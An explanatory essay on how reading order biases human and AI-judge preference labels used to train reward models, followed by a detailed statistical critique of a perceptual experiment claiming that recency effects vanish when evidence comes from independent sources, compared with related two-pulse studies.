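# Order effects in human ratings of AI outputs, and whether independent sources remove them

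## How do human judgements become reward-model labels, and where does order come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's opinions of its outputs. These people, called raters, compare or score a sample of outputs. Each recorded judgement, such as "response 2 is better" or "4 out of 5", is a label. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels. The reward model then scores new outputs, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

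The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful or clear. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a rater has to read the material in some order, and changing the order can change the verdict, which is called an order effect. The effect is called recency if later material counts for more, and primacy if earlier material does.

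### From the screen to the label

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and a language model has written two responses. Companies differ in what they do next, and most don't publish their procedures. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published both their data and their procedure in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, so this example follows theirs.

The rater sees the prompt with response 1 and response 2, and first scores each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities. The rater then compares the two by picking a number from −3 ("response 1 is much better") to 3 ("response 2 is much better"). Zero is not an option, so the only alternative to choosing a side is to declare that neither response is valid. Wang and colleagues left out the tie to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

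Three to five raters judge each pair independently. If four raters mark the bread pair 1, 2, 2 and −2, the procedure keeps the three closest marks (1, 2 and 2), averages them and rounds the result to 2, which means response 2 is better. The fourth rater's −2 does not affect the label. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose three closest marks spanned more than two points and pairs whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118. The filtering raised weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), from 0.49 to 0.88.

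That is a big improvement in agreement, but raters can also agree because they share a bias. If all four saw response 2 last, and reading it last made them favor it, the filter would keep the pair and count it as clean.

The training data keeps even less information about the bread pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the usual format of a preference data set as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with no record of which response the rater read first.

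### Choices, rankings and scores

A pairwise choice records which output the rater preferred, and sometimes how strongly. Developers usually discard the strength. Lambert notes that even data from an eight-point preference scale ends up labelled only "chosen" and "rejected", although a few training methods do use the strength.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one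 prompt together. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a response that benefits from its place on the screen can have that advantage in all eight.

A score from 1 to 5 rates one response on its own. Developers can later turn scores into pairs by matching a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, but this loses some information. In the data of Wang and colleagues, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The same team's early experiments with pairs derived from scores produced lacklustre reward models. The formats are therefore not interchangeable, and order may not affect them in the same way. A response scored alone has no left or right position, so the only order involved is its place in the sequence of responses the rater scores.

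These judgements are close calls, whatever the format. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained raters agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, some from carelessness, and some could come from the order in which raters saw the outputs.

### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, reward models use log-odds. If a share p of raters prefers response 2, the log-odds of that preference are

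ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. An even split gives 0. A majority of 73% gives about 1, a majority of 88% gives about 2, and a minority of 27% gives about −1. The scale has no top or bottom, so several influences can add up on it without ever producing a probability above 100%.

It also shows that a small bias matters a good deal between two similar responses and hardly at all between a good one and a terrible one. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a response last adds 0.2 to the log-odds in its favour. This raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 55%, but a 95% chance only to about 96%.

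The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a score and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B

or, written as a probability,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

Training a reward model means adjusting the scores until the model gives high probability to the choices that raters actually made. For each label, the quantity to make small is

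loss = −ln P(chosen response beats rejected response).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

In the bread example, suppose the reward model gives response 2 a score of 1.5 and response 1 a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers response 2 is 73%. If the rater chooses response 2, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses response 1, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient nearly three times as large. If ten raters label the pair and seven choose response 2, the average loss is lowest when the difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so with enough training on this pair alone the difference would settle there.

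But if two of those seven chose response 2 only because they read it last, the raters would have split five to five without the order effect, and the right gap would have been zero. The formula has no term for reading order, so the whole 0.85 goes into the score of response 2 as if it were quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that the model, though useful because it gives a simple loss, leaves out many of the things that make preferences vary.

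### What human labels are for now

In the 2022 InstructGPT recipe, the reward model learned only from human comparisons. Training now combines these with two other kinds of feedback. AI judges are language models that compare or grade outputs in place of a person. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests.

Price explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Verifiable rewards are also cheap and have taken over much of the training in mathematics and programming, but they are of little use for deciding which of two correct explanations is clearer.

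Human labels are still used mainly in that second kind of work, and often indirectly. NVIDIA publishes the recipes for its Nemotron models, which makes them a useful case. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a conventional reward model, fitted to human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company instead used a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes out a verdict. Training rewarded that model for matching reference scores and rankings, and much of the reference data came from human preference collections. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a larger generative reward model, which also judges responses in pairs, for chat training. Training for programming and tool use relied largely on automatic checks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps the same general sequence for the larger of its two models.

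Human labels therefore feed straight into scores in fewer places, but they may now serve as the answer key for an AI judge, and any order effect in the labels remains in the answer key. Removing the human raters doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI judge also receives two responses in some order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the known faults of AI feedback.

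Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This seems fair as a broad summary, but order effects are an exception. Collecting more labels reduces noise, but hiring more raters does not reduce a consistent bias toward the response in one position unless the responses also switch positions.

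### Three places where order can enter

Raters encounter at least three kinds of order, and evidence about one kind may be of little use for understanding the others.

Order can enter while the rater is judging a single response. Suppose the rater reads the confident, well-written opening of response 1, then reaches a claim about starch that seems doubtful, then looks it up and finds that it is true. Each step gives the rater evidence about the quality of the response, and either the earlier or the later evidence may count for more. Lambert mentions a bias in which the beginning of a response has an outsized influence on the verdict.

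Order can also affect the judgement in two ways when a rater compares two responses. Position bias favours the response in one position by a constant amount, whatever its quality. Recency weighting makes the quality of the later response count for more than the quality of the earlier one. If the later response is poor, position bias towards the later place would still help it, while recency weighting would hurt it.

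Finally, order can enter across a working session. The rater may have judged sixty other items before reaching the bread question. A mediocre response can look good after a run of bad ones, or the rater may have settled into giving threes. This influence of earlier items in a session on the current judgement is called carryover, and it can affect both single scores and comparisons. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on raters' preferences as one of the field's open questions.

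In a perception study, *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources*, Bagheri, Keramati and colleagues (2025) had people judge two short bursts of moving dots. The order of the bursts affected the judgements, except when the bursts moved at right angles to each other, which the researchers count as a change of source. If order stops mattering once the evidence comes from different sources, perhaps developers could remove order effects from their labels in the same way, for instance by comparing responses from different models or by spreading the judgements over different raters.

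However, models and raters have little in common with a direction of motion. The dots also provided successive evidence about one question, whereas most reward-model labels come from comparisons between two responses, made one after another in a long session.

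## What did the experiment on independent perceptual sources find?

Bagheri and colleagues posted their experiment in June 2025. Two men and two women aged 24 to 34 took part, none of whom knew the experiment's purpose. Three did 1,200 trials each and the fourth did 1,800.

When both bursts of dots moved in the same direction, people were more accurate if the stronger burst came last, which is a recency effect. This effect vanished when the bursts moved at right angles to each other. It is unclear how reliable these findings are, because there is little data and because, in most two-burst trials, nobody could have seen whether the directions matched.

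### The task

On each trial, the participant watched white dots on a black screen and judged which way they were moving. The dots appeared in 600-millisecond pulses. Some trials had one pulse, and others had two, separated by 500 or 1,000 milliseconds of black screen.

In each pulse, the computer moves a fixed share of the dots, called the coherence, together in one direction and scatters the rest at random. In a typical pulse, most of the dots are random. *Integration of Direction Cues Is Invariant to the Temporal Gap between Them* (Kiani, Churchland and Shadlen, 2013) describes this method for the earlier two-pulse task that this one closely follows. At 50% coherence, a trained person almost never gets the direction wrong. At 6.4% the direction is hard to make out, and at 0% the dots have no shared direction.

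The two pulses in each two-pulse trial had different coherences, each 0, 6.4 or 12.8%. One pulse was therefore always stronger, so the researchers could compare trials where the stronger pulse came first with trials where it came second.

The dots could move right, up, left or down. Participants pressed one key for "right or up" and another for "left or down". The correct key was always the same for both pulses, so if the dots moved right in the first, they moved right or up in the second. After answering, participants pressed another key to report high or low confidence, and then heard whether they had been correct.

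This answer rule also explains what "source" means in the experiment. Right followed by right counts as the same source, and right followed by up counts as different sources. Nothing else changed between the two conditions. The participant looked at the same kind of dots on the same screen and answered the same question. Neither condition had a second informant who might have been more reliable than the first or might have copied the first.

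Bagheri and colleagues treat directions at right angles as separate sources because they think the visual system processes them with different sensory mechanisms. This kind of independence is reasonable to study, but it is narrow. Participants may also not have treated the two directions as separate. Right and up both lie within 45 degrees of the top right corner of the screen, and left and down both lie within 45 degrees of the bottom left, so a participant could have done the task properly by asking only "top right or bottom left?" on every trial.

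Before the experiment, participants practised until they answered correctly about 80–86% of the time. Before each practice block, the researchers told them whether to expect horizontal or vertical motion. In the experiment, all four directions appeared in random order.

### How large was the order effect?

Bagheri and colleagues measured the order effect with a logistic regression, which adds up influences on the log-odds of a correct answer:

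log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁S + b₂D + b₃SD

Here S is 1 if the stronger pulse came first and 0 if it came last, and D is 1 if the two directions differed and 0 if they matched. (The paper doesn't state this coding, but the reported p-values fit it.) The order effect is b₁ when the directions match and b₁ + b₃ when they differ, so the interaction, b₃, is the difference between the two effects.

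With all four participants pooled, b₁ was −0.287 (p = 0.004). The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if order had no effect. The minus sign means that putting the stronger pulse first made people less accurate, which is a recency effect. The interaction was +0.335 (p about 0.016). The order effect with different sources was therefore

−0.287 + 0.335 = +0.048

which is close to nothing, and leans slightly towards primacy.

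Participants were correct on 65.7% of same-source trials. If accuracy in the two orders was equally far above and below that figure, a difference of 0.287 in log-odds means they were correct on about 68.9% of trials when the stronger pulse came last and 62.4% when it came first, a gap of about 6.5 percentage points. With different sources, accuracy was about one point higher when the stronger pulse came first.

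Bagheri and colleagues tested the difference between conditions soundly, because the interaction compares the two order effects directly. Researchers often infer a difference when an effect is significant in one condition but not in the other. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that this doesn't follow, because two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Bagheri and colleagues took the interaction to mean that adaptive gain, a proposed mechanism that amplifies later evidence, is sensitive to where the evidence comes from.

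### Gaps, accuracy and confidence

The length of the gap between the pulses also varied. Bagheri and colleagues report that accuracy did not depend on it (coefficient 0.184, p = 0.278), and that this held equally for both kinds of source (interaction −0.005, p = 0.97).

This looks right as a statement about average accuracy. But the 0.184 comes from a larger regression in which the influence of each pulse can change with the gap. The coefficient for the gap alone is therefore the gap's estimated effect when both pulses have 0% coherence, and the experiment had no such trials.

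In the supplementary results for the same regression, the influence of the first pulse fell as the gap grew, with a coefficient of −3.122 (p = 0.011). The coefficient was negative for all four participants, though significant for only one. If the researchers entered the gap in seconds and coherence as a fraction, as the size of the other coefficients suggests, the weight on the first pulse dropped from about 3.8 after a 500-millisecond gap to about 2.2 after a 1,000-millisecond gap. The weight on the second pulse stayed near 4.5.

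This looks a lot like ordinary forgetting. The regression has several coefficients, so one of them reaching p = 0.011 is not strong evidence. Still, it is about as strong as the evidence for the effect of source, and more consistent from person to person. If people forget some of the first pulse while they wait, that alone would produce a recency effect, and it isn't obvious why a change of direction should stop it.

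Accuracy was similar for the two kinds of source, at 65.7% with the same source and 64.0% with different sources. But the order regression's coefficients, averaged over the two orders, imply that people were nearly three points more accurate with different sources, whereas the reported accuracies show them 1.7 points less accurate. Overall accuracy, at 65.1%, is also about twice as close to the same-source figure as to the different-source one, and the same is at least roughly true for each participant. That would make sense if there were twice as many same-source trials, but the second direction was random, so the two kinds should have been about equally common. Perhaps the regression and the averages used different sets of trials. These discrepancies don't change the order effect much, but they are a reason to rerun the analysis.

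Participants were more likely to report high confidence when the sources differed (0.234, p about 0.018), by six percentage points at most, but they were not clearly more accurate. The order of the pulses had no significant effect on confidence (0.101, p = 0.304). The researchers had not predicted that different sources would raise confidence, and they suggest that participants may have felt that the two directions reinforced each other.

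### Did the order effect really disappear?

The paper's title claims that the recency effect *disappears*, but an estimate near zero is not enough to establish that. As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data were too weak to detect one. Knowing the range of effects consistent with the data helps to tell these apart.

Bagheri and colleagues do not give such a range for trials with different sources, but it is possible to work one out from the numbers they do give. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, provide the formula. For a p-value P,

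z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln P)

and the standard error, which measures how imprecise an estimate is, equals the size of the estimate divided by z.

For the same-source effect, P = 0.004 gives z = 2.88 and a standard error of about 0.100 (0.287 / 2.88). For the interaction, P = 0.016 gives z = 2.41 and a standard error of about 0.139.

The interaction is the difference between two order effects, one for each kind of source. Those two effects come from separate trials, so their squared standard errors add up to the squared standard error of the difference. (This is the usual way to compare two independent estimates, a problem that the same two statisticians take up in *Interaction revisited* (2003).) The calculation can then run backwards:

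standard error with different sources = √(0.139² − 0.100²) ≈ 0.097

95% interval = 0.048 ± 1.96 × 0.097, or about −0.14 to +0.24

Half of the original effect is −0.14, which is at the edge of this interval. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a recency effect about half the original size, or roughly three percentage points of accuracy, to a primacy effect of more than five points. It would be fair to say that the effect got smaller in the pooled data, but they don't show that it disappeared.

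### Four participants

Even that interval is too narrow for conclusions about people in general. The regression, as written, has no term for differences between participants, so it treats thousands of trials from only four people as independent evidence. The table gives each participant's results, and its last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Participant | Order effect, same source | Change when sources differ | Order effect, different sources |
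|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.434 (p = 0.051) | +0.448 (p = 0.149) | +0.014 |
| 2 | −0.317 (p = 0.134) | −0.061 (p = 0.842) | −0.378 |
| 3 | −0.462 (p = 0.038) | +0.517 (p = 0.081) | +0.055 |
| 4 | −0.118 (p = 0.495) | +0.328 (p = 0.173) | +0.210 |
| Pooled | −0.287 (p = 0.004) | +0.335 (p = 0.016) | +0.048 |

The interaction was not significant for any individual participant. For participant 2 it had the opposite sign, with a slightly larger recency effect for different sources than for the same source.

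In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) make a respectable case for experiments with very few participants. They argue that if each person does many trials under tight control, each person is a complete experiment, and the second participant replicates the first. They note that Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that vision science has relied on small groups for decades without an obvious replication crisis.

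But this defence depends on each person providing enough data to show the effect alone, and here they didn't. If all the trial types were about equally common, participants 1 to 3 each did around 800 two-pulse trials, or 200 for each combination of order and source. If the interaction were as large as the pooled estimate, one person's data from that many trials would have only about a 20% chance of showing a significant result. An 80% chance would take roughly 5,000 two-pulse trials per person. Weak individual results are therefore likely whether or not the effect exists, so they aren't evidence against it, but they can't count as four replications of it either.

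The alternative is to use the four people as a small sample of people in general. In that case, as Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, the thing to count is participants and not trials. Treating each person's estimate as a single data point gives the following:

- The same-source order effect averages −0.33, with a 95% interval from about −0.58 to −0.08.
- The interaction averages +0.31, with an interval from about −0.10 to +0.72 (p about 0.10).
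- The different-source order effect averages −0.02, with an interval from about −0.42 to +0.37.

The recency effect with a single source still holds under this treatment, which is fairly impressive with four people, but the effect of changing the source does not. The interval for different sources now includes the full original recency effect, not just half of it.

### Pulses without a direction

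The experiment has a more basic problem, which more participants would not have fixed. Bagheri and colleagues do not report this problem; it is inferred from their description of the design.

Two-pulse trials used three levels of coherence, and the two pulses always had different levels. That allows six ordered pairs:

- 0% then 6.4%
- 0% then 12.8%
- 6.4% then 0%
- 12.8% then 0%
- 6.4% then 12.8%
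- 12.8% then 6.4%

The first four contain a pulse with 0% coherence. The computer still assigned that pulse a direction, but none of the dots followed it.

When 12.8% of the dots move right in the first pulse and the second pulse has 0% coherence, the trial counts as same source if the computer labels the second pulse "right" and as different sources if it labels it "up". Both versions look the same to the participant, with a weak drift to the right followed by dots jumping about at random. The correct key is also the same, because right and up share a key. Participants can't tell the two versions apart, so whether a trial counts as same source or different sources can't affect their answers.

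Only the last two pairs, 6.4% with 12.8% in either order, can test the effect of source. If the pairs were equally common, these two make up a third of the two-pulse trials, or about 1,200 of the 3,600 across four participants. The other 2,400 or so add only noise to the comparison between sources. The earlier experiment by Kiani and colleagues would not have had this problem, since its two-pulse trials used coherences of 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8%, so every pulse had a direction to see.

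This makes the size of the interaction rather hard to believe. The pooled interaction is roughly an average over the six pairs, so if the true interaction is zero in four of them, it must be about 1.0 in the other two to give an average of 0.335. At this level of accuracy, 1.0 in log-odds is a change of more than 20 percentage points. Changing the direction of one pulse would have to shift the order effect by more than 20 points, when the order effect itself was only 6.5 points. The pooled estimate is imprecise, so the true interaction in those two pairs could be a good deal smaller than 1.0, but then much of the published figure would be due to chance.

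The researchers say that the pattern holds for all three combinations of coherence, and they refer to a supplementary figure that breaks the results down. But the only combination they single out in the caption is 0% followed by 12.8%, alongside the pooled data for all combinations. If the results for that combination differed between same-source and different-source trials, they did so even though the two kinds of trial looked identical to the participants. The difference would probably be due to chance. A less likely explanation is that a quirk in the program that drew the dots left some trace of the assigned direction in the 0% pulses.

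If the source label means nothing in most trials, it makes sense to ignore it in those trials and estimate one order effect across both kinds of source. Averaging −0.287 and +0.048 gives about −0.12, with a rough interval from −0.26 to +0.02, which is less than three percentage points of accuracy. According to the same caption, the recency pattern is strong enough to remain when the two kinds of source are combined. The combined estimate does still point towards recency, but it is less than half the size of the headline figure and no longer clearly different from zero.

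The 0% pulses may also explain why participants were more accurate than a "perfect accumulator", a model that adds up the evidence from both pulses without losing any. Bagheri and colleagues converted each person's accuracy on single pulses into an amount of evidence, then used it to predict that person's accuracy with two. The model predicted 60.3% accuracy overall, and participants reached 65.1%.

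Participants could have outperformed the "perfect" model by ignoring a pulse that was pure noise, whatever its source, because the model gives both pulses full weight. Suppose someone gets 65% right on a single pulse at 12.8% coherence and 50% right at 0%. For the two together, the model predicts about 61%, because the second pulse adds noise and no evidence. A person who notices that one pulse is just noise and ignores it stays at 65%.

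Anyone can check all of this, because Bagheri and colleagues have made their data and code public. They could first rerun the order regression on the 6.4% and 12.8% pairs alone, and then on the pairs with a 0% pulse as a control. If the interaction also appears in the control pairs, it cannot be an effect of source. Even the first analysis would give only a rough answer, because an interaction estimated from about 1,200 trials has a margin of error of around ±0.5, which is larger than the effect the paper reports.

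## Do other perceptual experiments find the same order effect?

Some do, and some find the opposite. In two other experiments with pulses of moving dots, the later pulse counted for more, as Bagheri and colleagues also found. In a larger and more recent experiment with nearly the same task, the earlier pulse counted for more, as it did in one with pictures of faces and cars.

Only one of these experiments changed the source between pulses. The recency effect disappeared in that experiment, but mainly because people made worse use of a strong second pulse.

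### The original two-pulse task

Kiani and colleagues designed the two-pulse task to test whether people lose evidence while they wait for more. Five people, including one author, each did between 2,400 and 3,300 trials. The dots moved left or right in pulses of 120 milliseconds, a fifth as long as those Bagheri and colleagues used, with a gap of 0, 120, 360 or 1,080 milliseconds between pulses. The dots always moved in the same direction in both pulses, and participants knew this, so there was only one source.

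The researchers measured the order effect with this regression, where C₁ and C₂ are the coherences of the first and second pulse:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁(C₁ + C₂) + b₂(C₂ − C₁)

This gives the first pulse a weight of b₁ − b₂ and the second a weight of b₁ + b₂. If b₂ is zero, only the pulses' total matters. The estimate of b₂ was 1.16 (p = 0.002), so the second pulse had more weight, which is a recency effect.

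The order effect is fairly small. If the researchers entered coherence as a fraction, as their other coefficients suggest, then showing a 12.8% pulse after a 3.2% pulse instead of before it raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.16 × 0.192, or about 0.22. For someone who gets 80% of trials right, that would raise accuracy by three to four percentage points.

Kiani and colleagues found the same effect in a second test. Because the dots move partly at random, two pulses with the same coherence can contain different amounts of motion in the correct direction. They measured this chance variation and checked how well it predicted the answers on trials where both pulses had the same coherence. Variation in the second pulse had more than twice the influence of variation in the first (coefficients of 59.9 and 27.0).

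The length of the gap did not clearly affect accuracy. Participants also outperformed the perfect accumulator, and 0% pulses can't explain this here, because the two-pulse trials had none. Kiani and colleagues think that people waste some of the first pulse, even when it is the only one. Accuracy on single pulses would then understate how much information a person can get from a pulse, so the prediction for two pulses would be too low. They speculate that participants spent part of the first pulse trying to work out how hard the trial was and whether a second pulse was coming.

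### Two pulses in two places

Five months before Bagheri and colleagues, Majidpour, Sanayei and colleagues tested a change of source in *Better than expected performance effect depends on the spatial location* (2025). In the Majidpour experiment, a source is a place on the screen. Seven participants kept their eyes on the centre while pulses of 150 milliseconds appeared at the centre, above it or below it. The gap between two pulses was 0, 480 or 1,080 milliseconds, and participants knew in advance where each pulse would appear. The researchers collected 47,947 trials. Every pulse in a two-pulse trial had a visible direction, so all the two-pulse trials could test the effect of place.

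The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the stronger pulse came last, followed by the percentage when it came first.

| Coherences of the two pulses | Both at the centre | Both above or both below | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% and 6.4% | 66.2 / 65.1 | 66.3 / 62.4 | 63.9 / 64.8 |
| 3.2% and 12.8% | 79.1 / 76.5 | 75.7 / 72.4 | 71.2 / 71.5 |
| 6.4% and 12.8% | 81.0 / 78.1 | 78.1 / 75.0 | 76.7 / 77.1 |

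Only the three differences in the "both above or both below" column are significant. That alone doesn't show that the conditions differ, but the published numbers allow a rough test. If all nine combinations of coherence were equally common, each percentage in the last two columns comes from about 1,800 trials. The order effect then averages +3.5 percentage points when both pulses appear in the same place away from the centre, and −0.6 when they appear in different places. These averages differ by about 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.4.

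This is firmer evidence than the interaction that Bagheri and colleagues reported. But the calculation pools the trials of all seven people, so the result is much less certain for people in general. Majidpour and colleagues seem to have pooled their trials too, since the same method reproduces their three significant p-values almost exactly.

When the two pulses appeared in different places rather than the same off-centre place, accuracy was 2.8 points lower if the stronger pulse came last and 1.2 points higher if it came first. The order effect therefore shrank mainly because people got less out of the second pulse, not because they made better use of the neglected first one.

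Majidpour and colleagues suggest a reason. Moving attention to a new place takes about 150 milliseconds, as long as the pulse itself, so participants may have missed the end of the first pulse or the start of the second. In line with this, participants did better than a perfect accumulator when both pulses appeared in the same off-centre place, and worse when they appeared in different places. Part of the shortfall may be an artefact, since accuracy on single pulses was slightly higher in the different-place sessions, which raised the standard participants were compared with. If missing part of the second pulse cancels out a tendency to give that pulse too much weight, the order effect disappears even though the person is making two mistakes.

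The gaps complicate the interpretation further. When the researchers split the trials by gap, they found the recency effect mostly in trials with no gap, where two pulses in the same place follow each other without a break. Trials with a gap therefore had little recency for a change of place to remove, and trials without one are those where a shift of attention should be most disruptive.

That finding also conflicts with the other experiments. Bagheri and colleagues reported recency with gaps of 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, and Kiani and colleagues found that, in trials with a gap, accidental motion had a stronger influence in the second pulse. Majidpour and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on their trials with gaps. The second pulse had more influence at the centre (p = 0.001) but not in the same off-centre place (p = 0.75), even though the order effect on accuracy had been clearest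 there.

### When the first pulse counts for more

In November 2026, Parés-Pujolràs, Geuzebroek and colleagues reported the reverse effect in two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants (*Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels*). They adapted the task from Kiani and colleagues, keeping its dot density and speed. Yellow dots marked the pulses, which lasted 200 milliseconds, and blue dots moved at random before, between and after them. Both pulses came from one source and always moved in the same direction.

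People were more accurate when the stronger pulse came first. The coefficient that was +1.16 for Kiani and colleagues was −0.11 in the first experiment and −0.12 in the second (p < 0.001 in both). Only the signs can be compared, because Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues rescaled coherence for each participant. In a regression that estimated the influence of each pulse separately, the coefficients for the first and second pulses were 0.26 and 0.16 in the first experiment, and 0.31 and 0.06 in the second.

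In the second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect by making short gaps more common. They thought people would be less likely to stop paying attention if the next pulse came soon, but the change didn't help. Their regressions also account for differences between participants, and they had more than forty participants, so this is the best evidence so far about order effects in the two-pulse task.

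*Flexibility in choosing decision policies in gathering discrete evidence over time* (Golmohamadian, Faraji and colleagues, 2025) also found primacy. Fifteen people judged whether two noisy pictures, each shown for 50 milliseconds, were of faces or cars. The first picture counted for more than the second (coefficient −0.13, p < 0.001). The same people then did the task by ear, telling speech from street noise, and order had no detectable effect (−0.002, p = 0.96).

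The researchers conclude that the brain weighs evidence differently in sight and in hearing. This is possible, but the sounds influenced the answers much less than the pictures did. The coefficient for the total evidence was 0.18 for sounds and 0.47 for pictures. An order effect of the same relative size would have been about −0.05 for sounds, and with a standard error of 0.03 the data can't rule that out.

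Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues offer several possible reasons why such similar tasks give opposite results. Their participants had longer to prepare for the first pulse. They also saw only two levels of difficulty, which may have made it easier to settle on a fixed amount of evidence as good enough. The researchers had set the difficulty using single pulses, which may have taught participants to rely on the first one. Participants also learned how well they had done only at the end of each block of trials.

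The last of these differences lines up with the results across all five experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Evidence from one source | Told after each answer whether it was correct | Pulse that counted for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiani and colleagues | 5 | Moving dots | Yes | Second |
| Majidpour and colleagues | 7 | Moving dots | Yes | Second |
| Bagheri and colleagues | 4 | Moving dots | Yes | Second |
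| Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues | 22 and 21 | Moving dots | No | First |
| Golmohamadian and colleagues | 15 | Pictures | No | First |
| Golmohamadian and colleagues | 15 | Sounds | No | Neither, as far as the data show |

This makes some sense, because a person who makes up their mind after the first pulse and stops looking will make avoidable mistakes, and regular feedback might teach them to keep watching. But it would not explain why they give the second pulse *too much* weight. The five experiments also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The three with recency have the fewest participants, and Kiani and Majidpour trained theirs heavily. A peer reviewer of *Perceptual glimpses are locally accumulated and globally maintained at distinct processing levels* pointed out that its participants were much less skilled than those in earlier work. They got about 85% right after 400 milliseconds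 of motion at 33–45% coherence, while the earlier participants got about 90% right after 240 milliseconds at 12.8%.

### Four ways to weigh two pulses

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these effects, and they make different predictions about what a change of source should do. A weighted sum of the two pulses makes them easier to compare:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of evidence for the correct answer in the first and second pulse, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the person gives them. The person answers correctly if the total is above zero. Suppose a strong pulse provides 2 units of evidence and a weak one provides 1. If both weights are 1, the total before noise is 3 in either order, so there is no order effect.

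The simplest way for order to matter is a leaky memory, where some of the evidence from the first pulse fades before the second arrives, so w₁ falls below 1. If 80% is left after half a second, the total is 0.8 × 1 + 2 = 2.8 when the strong pulse comes last and 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 when it comes first. This is a recency effect, and it should grow with the gap between pulses. After one second only 64% is left, and the totals are 2.64 and 2.28. Changing the source between pulses shouldn't stop the fading.

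Leaky memory does not easily explain the effects of gap length. Neither Kiani and colleagues nor Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues found that accuracy dropped overall as the gap grew, and Kiani and colleagues reject a leak for this reason. In Majidpour and colleagues' data, the recency effect shrank with longer gaps, whereas a leak should have made it grow. The main evidence for a leak is Bagheri and colleagues' supplementary regression, in which the weight of the first pulse fell as the gap grew.

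Accumulation that stops at a bound produces primacy. The person adds up evidence as it comes in and commits to an answer once the total is a set distance from zero in either direction (the bound), so later evidence has no effect. w₂ is 0 on trials where the total reaches the bound during the first pulse, and between 0 and 1 on trials where it does so during the second. Averaged over many trials, the second pulse therefore counts for less than the first. Because of noise, the total sometimes reaches the bound for the wrong answer. This happens more often when the first pulse is weak, and a strong second pulse then comes too late to correct the mistake.

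Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues reproduced their accuracy data with a model of this kind that has only three adjustable numbers, one for the bound and one for each level of coherence. In recordings of the participants' brain activity, a signal that researchers associate with accumulating evidence was only about half as large after the second pulse as after the first, and it was smaller when the first pulse had been strong. This is what we would expect if people were often already at or close to the bound when the second pulse arrived. Some models in which people attend less to the second pulse also reproduced the order effect, but the bounded model did best once the comparison penalised extra complexity.

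If people stop accumulating evidence once the total reaches a bound, the source shouldn't matter either, because only the amount of evidence counts. But a new source might lead the person to start a fresh decision. To explain recency, Kiani and colleagues similarly suggest that people stop accumulating evidence from the first pulse once they have enough, then start again when a second pulse appears. So a bound can produce either primacy or recency, depending on whether the person starts a new decision.

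Adaptive gain, the explanation that Bagheri and colleagues favour, works on w₂ from the other side. Seeing the first pulse makes the person more sensitive to later evidence that resembles it. If this raises w₂ to 1.2, the total is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 when the strong pulse comes last and 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 when it comes first, which is recency. It matters what sets the size of the boost. If the boost were proportional to the strength of the first pulse, so that w₂ = 1 + kx₁ for some constant k, the total would be

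x₁ + x₂ + kx₁x₂

which is the same in both orders. A stronger first pulse would boost the second by more, and this would exactly make up for coming first. To produce recency, the boost has to depend less than proportionally on how strong the first pulse was.

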